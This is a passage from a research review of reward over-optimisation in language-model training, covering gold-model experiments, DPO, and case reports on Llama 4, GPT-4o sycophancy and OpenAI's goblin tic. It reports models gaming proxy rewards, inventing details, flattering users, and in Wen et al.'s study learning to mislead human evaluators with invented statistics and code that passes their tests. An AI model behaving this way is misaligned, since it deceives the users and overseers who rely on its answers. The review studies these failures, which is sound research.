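The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets. A judge's preference for long answers can't fully explain this, because picking the longest of eight answers increased length on WebGPT and RLCD but gave hardly any advantage. Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL penalty explains the difference. A policy that must write more while staying close to its usual style will tend to add description, because repetition would incur a larger penalty. Without the penalty, the length-only policy's win rates on WebGPT and RLCD fell to 53%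 and 51%.

However, a reward model trained on judgments of harmlessness gave slightly lower scores to longer answers, and training against it with PPO didn't make answers longer.

The result may reflect the weakness of learned rewards in 2023 as much as the effect of length. The WebGPT reward model predicted only 61.5% of held-out choices, while always picking the longer answer would have predicted 55.7%. *BLEUBERI* (2025) suggests that a simple reward can also compete with stronger reward models if it contains some information about content. It used BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer, as the reward. On four benchmarks, the resulting policies rivalled those trained with learned rewards.

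More recent evidence suggests that the gains do not depend on length. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B against a Skywork-V2 reward model using GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. The model's score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, rose from 77.2 to 90.6, while its average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. In a second run, they scaled down the reward for answers that were long compared with the rest of their group. The score reached 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens, about the same as before training. For the smaller Qwen3 4B, training without this adjustment lowered the AlpacaEval score from 40.1 to 33.9, while training with it raised the score to 44.1.

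In these runs, ordinary training doubled the length of the policy's answers, even though the reward model had done well on RM-Bench and Fein and colleagues had found only a weak link between the scores it gave and answer length.

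## Experiments that measure over-optimisation

To find the point where training stops helping, researchers need to measure the true reward repeatedly as a policy moves away from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues had human labellers compare summaries from policies trained to different degrees with a set of reference summaries. Such measurements are expensive because policies from nearby points in training differ only slightly, so telling them apart takes many comparisons. Many later experiments use a second reward model instead of people.

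### A large reward model in place of people

In 2022, Gao and colleagues introduced a way to measure over-optimisation in which a large reward model, called the gold model, defines the true reward. Their gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a policy against one of the proxies and scored the policy's answers with both that proxy and the gold model. If the policy over-optimises, the gold score levels off or falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

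*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxies because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully, and the difference in size imitates this limitation.

One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small proxy picked the best of 10 answers, it chose "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers it chose a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Gold scores on a single question are erratic, and smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

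### The two curves and their peaks

Both of the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n sampling, the KL formula given earlier has a short derivation. Suppose we rank every answer the policy might give by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. An ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range, while the best of n has a probability density of n·u^(n−1) at rank u. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over the selected answers. Since log u averages −1/n for those answers, this gives

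KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the KL divergence is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats, so d is 1.35. (If several answers can tie, the true figure is lower.)

The fitted curves for the gold reward, measured from the starting policy's average, are

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and also depend on the proxy's size and training data. In both curves, a larger b makes the gains fade sooner.

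Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), with a height of a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), with a height of b·e^(a/b − 1).

With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling, the gold reward peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers. Picking the best of 16 already achieves 90% of the peak gain. Beyond the peak, the gold reward falls slowly as n grows, and the whole gain is lost only when n reaches about 24 million.

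Reinforcement learning can reach that stage much more easily. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The fitted curve returns to zero when d is e (about 2.7) times its value at the peak, so a run that continued for about 2.7 times as long as it took to reach the peak would end up no better than it started.

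Gao and colleagues fitted these formulas to data rather than deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start of training, where its slope is infinite. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, at about 6 nats, and then used it to successfully predict results up to n = 60,000, at about 10 nats.

The two methods look more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead of KL divergence. On that scale, reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but peaked at a higher gold score.

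### What changes the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and let optimisation go further before those scores fell. In the reinforcement learning runs, a was nearly the same for proxies of every size, while b was smaller for larger proxies. A small change in b has a large effect on the peak because b appears in an exponent. With a = 1, lowering b from 1/2 to 1/3 moves the peak from 7.4 to 55 nats and raises its height from 1.4 to 2.5.

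More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons, instead of once, lowered a proxy's loss on new pairs only from 0.686 to 0.684 (guessing would give 0.693). Training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

Policy size made less difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since it started from a higher gold score. But the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This comparison covers only two sizes, both small by current standards.

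The KL penalty worked like early stopping. At a given KL divergence, it let the policy reach a higher proxy score but didn't raise the gold score. Because this widened the gap between the two scores, Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other experiments.

They also used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new labels during training. If k fresh proxies each guide the policy over a distance of d/k, and a and b stay the same, the total gold reward is

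k · (d/k) · (a − b·log(d/k)) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

Fresh labels would then add b·d·log k. The paper does not test this prediction, which must fail for very large k because the formula breaks down over short distances.

A proxy's accuracy on new pairs is only a rough guide to how well it withstands optimisation. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal loss on new pairs were equally robust. But *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce different policies. One reason is that some errors matter more than others. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares the effects of errors at different levels of answer quality. Ordinary accuracy tests contain few of the highest-scoring answers, but if the errors are among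 those answers, performance can look acceptable at low KL divergence and then collapse as the divergence grows.

### How far the data can support training

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad and colleagues propose one, based on an upper limit for the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across answers, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer in the data is a candidate answer to a new prompt. The smaller of K and the logarithm sets the limit.

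The proof has two parts. The first part bounds, without using the data, how much a policy could gain from K nats even if it were chosen with every true reward known. The starting policy is independent of the rewards, which follow a normal distribution, so a standard inequality from information theory limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for any t > 0. The limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

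The second part does not depend on the KL divergence. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gives an average reward in expectation. At most, the policy can find the best of the 2pM answers, and the highest of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula covers the case where none of the answers suits the prompt.

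Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and policies whose gain comes within a constant factor of the limit, even when the labels are noisy. Additional comparisons have steeply diminishing returns under this formula. With p = 1, increasing their number from 1,000 to a million raises the limit set by the data by only 38%.

To test the prediction, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The policy generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the peak gold reward under best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Using the exponential tilting described earlier instead of best-of-n sampling gave similar results.

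The experiment shows clearly that returns diminish, but it gives weaker evidence for the exact formula. A curve in plain log M explained 99.0% in the same test and fitted slightly better when the smallest proxy had noisy labels, though √(log M) did better for the larger proxies. Because each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, the variety of prompts grew with the amount of data, and the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policies or involve people, and they list both as next steps.

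The practical rule is to let the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. With ten times as many comparisons, it can increase by at most about 2.3 nats, which for best-of-n sampling means multiplying n by ten. The rule doesn't give a starting value, because p is unknown in practice. A developer would have to find the peak once, using human judgements or a trusted test, and extrapolate from there. The rule also doesn't directly apply to reinforcement learning, which uses more KL divergence for the same effect.

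The proof assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models do generalise between answers, which the formula doesn't account for. This generalisation can also spread a bias towards lists from a few hundred pairs to other prompts.

### Over-optimisation in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but it can still over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, and tried seven strengths of KL penalty for each. In place of a gold score, they used the models' win rate against the summaries in the dataset, as judged by GPT-4.

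With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When the penalty was weak, most runs of the largest model did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO over-optimised less readily than the other two methods. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well.

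Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the DPO loss not fully determining the policy. Suppose the starting policy gives answers A and B equally often, and people prefer each half the time. The loss depends only on how the probability of A changes relative to that of B, so it is the same for a policy that gives A and B 50% of the time each as for one that gives them 1% of the time each and otherwise gives an answer nobody has compared. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved probability onto sequences outside the training data.

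The team also measured how well length explained the variation in DPO's implicit score, log(π(answer)/π₀(answer)). Length explained a larger share for weaker models and when the KL penalty was strong. They suggest that a model relies more on simple features when it has limited capacity or when the penalty keeps it close to the starting model. This would fit the theoretical argument that a reward model learns easy features first. Penalising length changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate but did not prevent over-optimisation, so the policies must have been exploiting other features as well.

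### When the gold score levels off

In a more recent experiment, the gold score stopped rising but hardly fell, never ending more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used policies and proxies from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Their gold score was the average of two Skywork-V2 reward models. They trained each policy for 600 steps with a mild KL penalty and calculated how much of the rise in proxy score had no matching rise in gold score. They attribute the small drop in gold score to the KL penalty, and the drop was larger in a run with a weaker penalty.

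They then tested the policies on short factual questions and on questions about made-up studies, laws and companies. The arrows show the change from before to after training.

| Policy | Proxy | Proxy gain without gold gain | Factual questions answered correctly | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 41% → 35% | 83% → 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 35% → 30% | 95% → 100% |
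| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 41% → 21% | 83% → 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 35% → 2% | 95% → 30% |

The two proxies were equally accurate on new pairs, at 79.8%, but the policies trained on them behaved in opposite ways. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident, specific answers, so its policies invented details. The Llama proxy gave higher scores to answers that explained how to look something up, and its policies left 67% and 98% of the factual questions unanswered. As a result, they gave fewer wrong answers, but also far fewer right ones.

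Neither proxy rewarded correctness much. When a user suggested a wrong answer, replies that accepted it had gold scores 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower than replies that didn't, but about the same proxy scores.

Style explains part of the unmatched gain. When the researchers removed formatting from the Qwen policy's answers, 35% of the unmatched gain under the Qwen proxy disappeared. The figure was 8% for the Llama policy and at most 4% under the Llama proxy. Length was associated with 14% to 30% of the gain, although this estimate is correlational and overlaps with the effect of formatting. Together, length and the style features that fixed rules could detect accounted for at most about half of the gain. Inventing details and deflecting questions probably explain some of the rest.

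### What a gold model can miss

A gold model may have the same style bias as the proxies. Suppose it adds 0.64 to an answer's score for having a list, and the proxy learns this bonus exactly. If a policy adds a list to a plain answer and changes nothing else, both scores rise by 0.64, which counts as a real improvement in the experiment. If the proxy instead learns a bonus of 0.80, only the extra 0.16 counts as error. The gap between the scores measures how badly the proxy copies the gold model, so it leaves out any bias that the gold model learned from people.

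Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models are substantially correlated with each other, and that their own experiment doesn't capture cases where labellers choose answers that only appear to be what they want. Lambert similarly points out that the gold labels are themselves another proxy. For the riddle whose answer is a sponge, the best of 30,000 answers described a pothole as a structural vulnerability. The gold model scored it 0.55, above the 0.48 it gave to "A sponge".

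Some gold models are also fairly inaccurate. The one in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) matched 75.2% of human choices on new pairs. This may be close to the best possible, because human labellers disagree with each other, but a model with this accuracy could still have a considerable bias towards style.

Wang and colleagues took more care over this problem. Their gold score favoured the shorter answer in 55.6% of pairs, so a bias towards length is unlikely to have hidden much over-optimisation. Model judges from two unrelated families agreed with the gold score on 85% to 87% of pairs. But model judges tend to favour formatted text, so their agreement can't rule out a shared bias towards formatting.

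Another design, which Lambert attributes to Anthropic, bases both scores on human choices. The researchers split a set of preference data in half, fit one reward model to each half, train the policy against the first and score it with both. Comparing the scores detects errors that depend on which examples the first model was trained on. It would miss a bias towards long answers if the labellers behind both halves shared it, because both models would learn to reward length.

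Gold-model curves probably understate how much style contributes to over-optimisation. The bias could also go the other way, because an optimised policy writes answers unlike those the gold model learned from, and the gold model may score some of them too low. Gao and colleagues' proxies were all smaller than their gold model, and a developer with a larger reward model might see a later peak. Stiennon and colleagues observed a fall with human judges too, so it isn't just an artefact of using gold models. They also saw over-optimisation when they replaced the reward model with ROUGE, a formula that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary.

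### Tests against people and known answers

Questions with known answers avoid the problem of a biased gold model. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length. The reward rose steadily, while a separate score for correctness stayed near zero. Accuracy on 320 new questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, because the model had learned to fill its limit of 256 tokens and most of its answers ended before they reached a verdict. Among the roughly 35 that reached one, 65.7% were correct, compared with 55.6% before training. The experiment shows that a pure style reward can rise without any gain in correctness, but provides little evidence that training on one damages legal reasoning.

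The best-known study with both human evaluators and known correct answers is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of such arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the problem's two easiest tests, to imitate how people check code.

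The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge whether answers were correct, with bonuses for correct judgements. The participants had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and did not know whether the model had written an answer before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted as correct |
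|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers to the same questions. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' answers as on those from before training.

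After training, the arguments were more consistent and included more convincing invented evidence, such as statistics. The programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, even when they failed many of the official ones. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead, correctness improved and the models misled people much less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that bugs may explain much of this result. They report in a longer post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that the training code cut each passage to 482 tokens, from an average of about 5,000. The remaining text was usually not enough to answer the question, and the reward models did not receive the passage at all. The policy could seldom work out the right answer and the reward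 model could not check it, so training could reward only arguments that sounded plausible.

They repeated the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model, using a newer language model and giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. This time correctness rose substantially along with the reward. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, correctness still improved, but much less.

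Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because real evaluators can't check long documents in the time available. They added that many companies also have to shorten long texts because they can't afford to train on them in full. The critics repeated only one of the three settings, and without human evaluators. In the programming task, they found that about 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the model's input limit, a smaller fault that may not explain the result.

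The human judgments are still evidence of what happens when a reward can't detect the truth. People accepted many more wrong answers, even with the passage in front of them and money at stake. The reading experiments are weak evidence that RLHF has this effect when the policy and the reward model can both see the facts. They resemble the earlier case, where labellers cannot check convincing wrong answers.

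## Case reports from deployed chatbots

Commercial chatbots are much larger than most of the models in these experiments. Their developers train them on several rewards at once and publish little about those rewards. Outsiders know about the chatbots' style biases mostly from incidents in which users noticed an odd habit and the developer partly explained it.

### Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download. The launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported a score of 1417 on LMArena, enough for second place. But that score was for what Meta called an "experimental chat version", which nobody could download.

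In Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), Lambert called the arena version's character "juvenile" but found the released version's tone reasonable. LMArena then published more than 2,000 battles with their prompts, answers and votes. In these battles, Llama 4 consistently gave longer, more formatted answers with frequent emojis, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The arena version fell from second place to fifth under style control, which adjusts for differences in answer length and formatting.

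LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked 32nd on 12 April.

Meta confirmed that it had used a different version but didn't explain how it had made it. In a statement quoted in *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, spokesperson Ashley Gabriel called it a "chat optimized version" that also performed well on LMArena. The launch post lists the stages of Maverick's post-training (light supervised training, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO) but doesn't identify the reward. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test questions. Users had reported uneven quality, which he attributed to services still setting up the model.

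The Decoder inferred from the published battles that Meta had tuned the model specifically for the benchmark. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later gave this some support when he told the Financial Times, as he was leaving the company, that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

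The long, cheerful answers could have come from a reward model fitted to arena votes, but Meta could also have produced them without one. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the arena's data, Meta tested 27 private variants there in March 2025, just before the release. Submitting many variants and keeping the one that wins the most votes is best-of-n sampling applied to whole chatbots, and it would favour any style that voters like. Even if all 27 variants were equally good, the top one would typically score about two standard errors above the average by chance. Meta hasn't disclosed whether it chose the experimental version this way.

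The fall to fifth place also doesn't measure how much of the 30-place gap between the two versions came from style. Style control subtracts the average value of length and formatting across all chatbots, so a chatbot with an unusually appealing style can keep some of the credit for it. The standard adjustment also ignores tone. In Chen and colleagues' data, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time before any adjustment, while emojis had almost no weight of their own. The emojis that observers noticed may therefore have won few votes, and length and cheerfulness may have won more.

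The case is good evidence that a version customised for human preference can rank far above another version of the same model and write in a noticeably different style. It doesn't show that a reward model caused the difference, or that the experimental version was less accurate. Meta didn't release that version, so outsiders couldn't run the usual tests of knowledge and reasoning on it.

### GPT-4o

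OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list "increased emoji usage" among the changes to GPT-4o on 29 January 2025, and fewer emojis and less elaborate Markdown among those on 27 March. On Twitter, the company announced the March change as "Fewer emojis 🙃". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that the updated model had just reached second place on LMArena. Fewer emojis evidently didn't prevent a high rank, although the update changed much else too. OpenAI didn't explain what made emojis more common or how it reduced them, so these changes can't be traced to a reward.

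OpenAI gave a much fuller account of the next update, which it released on 24 and 25 April. The release notes described "subtle changes" to the way GPT-4o responded. Users found that the updated model flattered them, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the chatbot receives before each conversation) late on Sunday 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

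Flattery of this kind can change an answer's advice as well as its style, for example by praising a bad plan instead of criticising it. Still, the case shows how a reward based on users' approval can go wrong.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A critic in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* called this explanation "paper thin". OpenAI gave more detail on 2 May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The company trains its chatbots on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and training data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

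A small shift in weights can reverse the direction of training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal subtracts 0.2 points for flattering the user and the thumbs signal adds 0.5. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.06 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it raises the total by 0.08. If β = 0.1, training would roughly halve the odds of flattery in the first case and more than double them in the second.

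A thumbs-up also carries less information than a preference pair, because the user rates one answer and may never see the blunter answer that would have been more useful. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' matched pairs, people chose the flattering version only about half the time. This need not conflict with OpenAI's account, since those judges were reading praise addressed to somebody else, whereas ChatGPT's users were reading praise of themselves.

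Before launch, OpenAI's offline tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Such user trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. The new reward also used these ratings, so it shared a source of error with the trials. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", and some were concerned about its tone and style, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users, which it later called the wrong decision.

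How much the thumbs data contributed is uncertain. OpenAI described its findings as an early assessment and wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It published no measurements or comparison with a version trained without the new signal. It added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to delay launches over behavioural problems, even when user trials went well.

OpenAI also promised to let users choose between several personalities. Demand became clearer in August, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default and many users complained about losing the old model's manner. In October, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised that users could have ChatGPT "use a ton of emoji" if they wanted. By January 2026 the settings included controls for warmth and emoji use. Offering several personalities avoids imposing one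 average taste on everyone, but developers then have more behaviours to train and reward.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how training for a chatbot personality called Nerdy led the company's models to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Nerdy's system prompt asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

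The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

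After GPT-5.4 arrived in March 2026, the creatures became even more common, and a second investigation looked at where they appeared. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Nerdy's prompt, which called for playful language, could explain some of this, but goblins were also becoming more common from one model to the next, so the team suspected the training.

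OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the model's answers to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out among the reward signals. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to give higher scores to answers containing either word.

That figure is a share of datasets, so it isn't comparable with the win rates from matched-pair tests. The answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, in which case the reward was partly working as intended. OpenAI didn't publish the size of the bonus or explain how it built the reward, which could have been a trained reward model or a model judge with instructions. The audit shows that the reward tended to favour answers with the tic in most of the datasets. Even a modest bonus could have made such a rare word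 much more common.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of goblin mentions came from responses without it. To see whether the habit was spreading, the team tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

One explanation is that the same network writes both Nerdy and ordinary answers. If training raises the log-odds of a rare word by the same amount in both, the word's frequency is multiplied by about the same factor in both. For example, a fivefold increase in the odds would take goblins from 1 in 100 Nerdy answers to about 1 in 20, and from 1 in 8,000 ordinary answers to about 1 in 1,600. Goblins would still be rare in ordinary answers, but ChatGPT gives far more ordinary answers than Nerdy ones.

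The habit could also spread through reused text. OpenAI trains its models partly on answers that earlier models wrote, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5. A model trained this way learns to imitate the whole example, so it can pick up a tic that no current reward favours. The team identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as similar tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

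Outside researchers have since tested how far such a habit spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on answers that always contained the word "goblin". They trained each model under one of 15 system prompts and tested it under the others. The habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". With a playful training prompt, it stayed mostly under that prompt, where the goblin rate was about 62 percentage points higher than the average under the other prompts.

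In tests of four habits, a habit tended to spread less when the training prompt moved the model's internal state further from its default. The average correlation was 0.72 for the Qwen model and 0.59 for the Llama model. Zhao and colleagues also limited the spread by adding a KL penalty that preserved the model's usual persona.

These results fit OpenAI's account reasonably well, because equal proportional growth still leaves a large gap between Nerdy answers and ordinary ones. They also make it plausible that some of the spread came from reused text. But the small models learned by imitating examples in which every answer mentioned a goblin, whereas OpenAI's models picked up an occasional mention through reinforcement learning.

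OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of goblins and other creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This confirms that the personality's prompt had been encouraging those mentions, but it doesn't test the effect of the reward, since the trained model stayed the same. OpenAI also removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data.

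These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the team found the cause. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. The increase shows that the habit could persist without the Nerdy prompt, but not how much of it came from the reward and how much from reused answers. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to discourage these mentions.

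Despite these gaps, this is the best-documented case of a verbal tic in a deployed chatbot being traced to a reward. OpenAI found evidence of the habit in the reward, the frequency of the words during training, the data for the next model and conversations with real users.

### Other habits reported in 2026

OpenAI corrected several other habits during 2026 without explaining their causes. According to OpenAI's release notes, an update to GPT-5.3 Instant in March reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…", and one to GPT-5.5 Instant in May reduced "overly long or bullet-heavy responses". The long, bullet-heavy style is consistent with a reward that favoured length and lists, but it could also have come from imitation of older answers or from a deliberate choice that users turned out to dislike.

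In August, Graham Barlow reported in TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* that ChatGPT had begun to swear unprompted. It first did so in a casual chat about a television series. His colleagues had noticed the same thing, and he found two Reddit threads about it. Such reports can show that a behaviour occurs, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many conversations they were drawn from.

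In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) review eight developers up to 1 October 2026 and report few comparable measurements for the newest models. They define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern that has little to do with what the situation requires. A high count alone is therefore not enough to identify a tic, because a technical answer may need to repeat a term.

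Developers can also change a chatbot before anyone measures it. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September and three days later replaced it, under the same name, with a version that repeated itself less. Two researchers who tested MiMo-V2.6-Pro that week could have tested different versions. Wu and colleagues recommend recording exactly which service produced each answer, and when.

### How much weight the cases can bear

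Deployed systems reveal some effects that the planted-bias experiments couldn't have shown. Those experiments mostly followed one reward through the training of one policy. OpenAI's accounts describe a reward that became harmful when combined with other changes, and a habit that reappeared in a successor model. They also include features that nobody had thought to test with matched pairs, such as mentions of goblins.

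Incidents become known only when people notice and dislike something. The word "goblin" is rare in ordinary answers, so a surge in its use is easy to see and count. An extra paragraph of padding in every answer might affect far more readers without prompting an investigation, especially if users in a trial preferred the longer version. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to which style biases are most common.

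The developers also decide what to disclose, and none of them published a controlled comparison that removed only the suspect reward. OpenAI had better access to the evidence than any outsider, but readers can't check its audit or look for causes the company missed.

Neither Meta nor OpenAI reported how accuracy changed as its chatbot's habit grew. A chatbot may have become more accurate while learning to mention goblins, because the same training included other rewards. These cases are evidence that commercial training can amplify unwanted style, but the evidence that training can do this without improving correctness comes from the experiments.

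## Trials of corrected reward models

Developers can try to correct a style bias by changing the preference data, changing the training loss, or adjusting the finished reward model's scores. A correction is useful only if the model still scores better answers higher and a policy trained on those scores improves. Most trials test how the corrected model ranks a fixed set of answers, and fewer test what a policy learns from it.

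### Changing the preference data

Zhang and colleagues tried the simplest fix, deleting the formatted answers from the training data, which removed 57% of their pairs. On matched pairs, the reward model's win rate for bold text fell from 89.0% to 49.0%, and its win rate for lists fell from 92.5% to 52.5%. But with so much less data, the model became worse at ranking answers in general. Its accuracy on RewardBench fell by 3.7 to 7.6 percentage points in each of the four categories. The researchers had excluded test pairs in which only one answer was formatted, so the drop didn't come simply from the model losing formatting as a cue.

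Another option is to add training pairs that contradict the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues searched the Skywork collection for pairs in which neither answer had a particular feature, such as jargon. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to include the feature, and the chosen answer remained preferred. The researchers mixed these pairs with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena and trained existing reward models further on the mixture.

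On average, disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to over-correction. Before correction, the reward models chose structured answers about as often as people did, and flattering answers less often, so there was no excess preference to remove.

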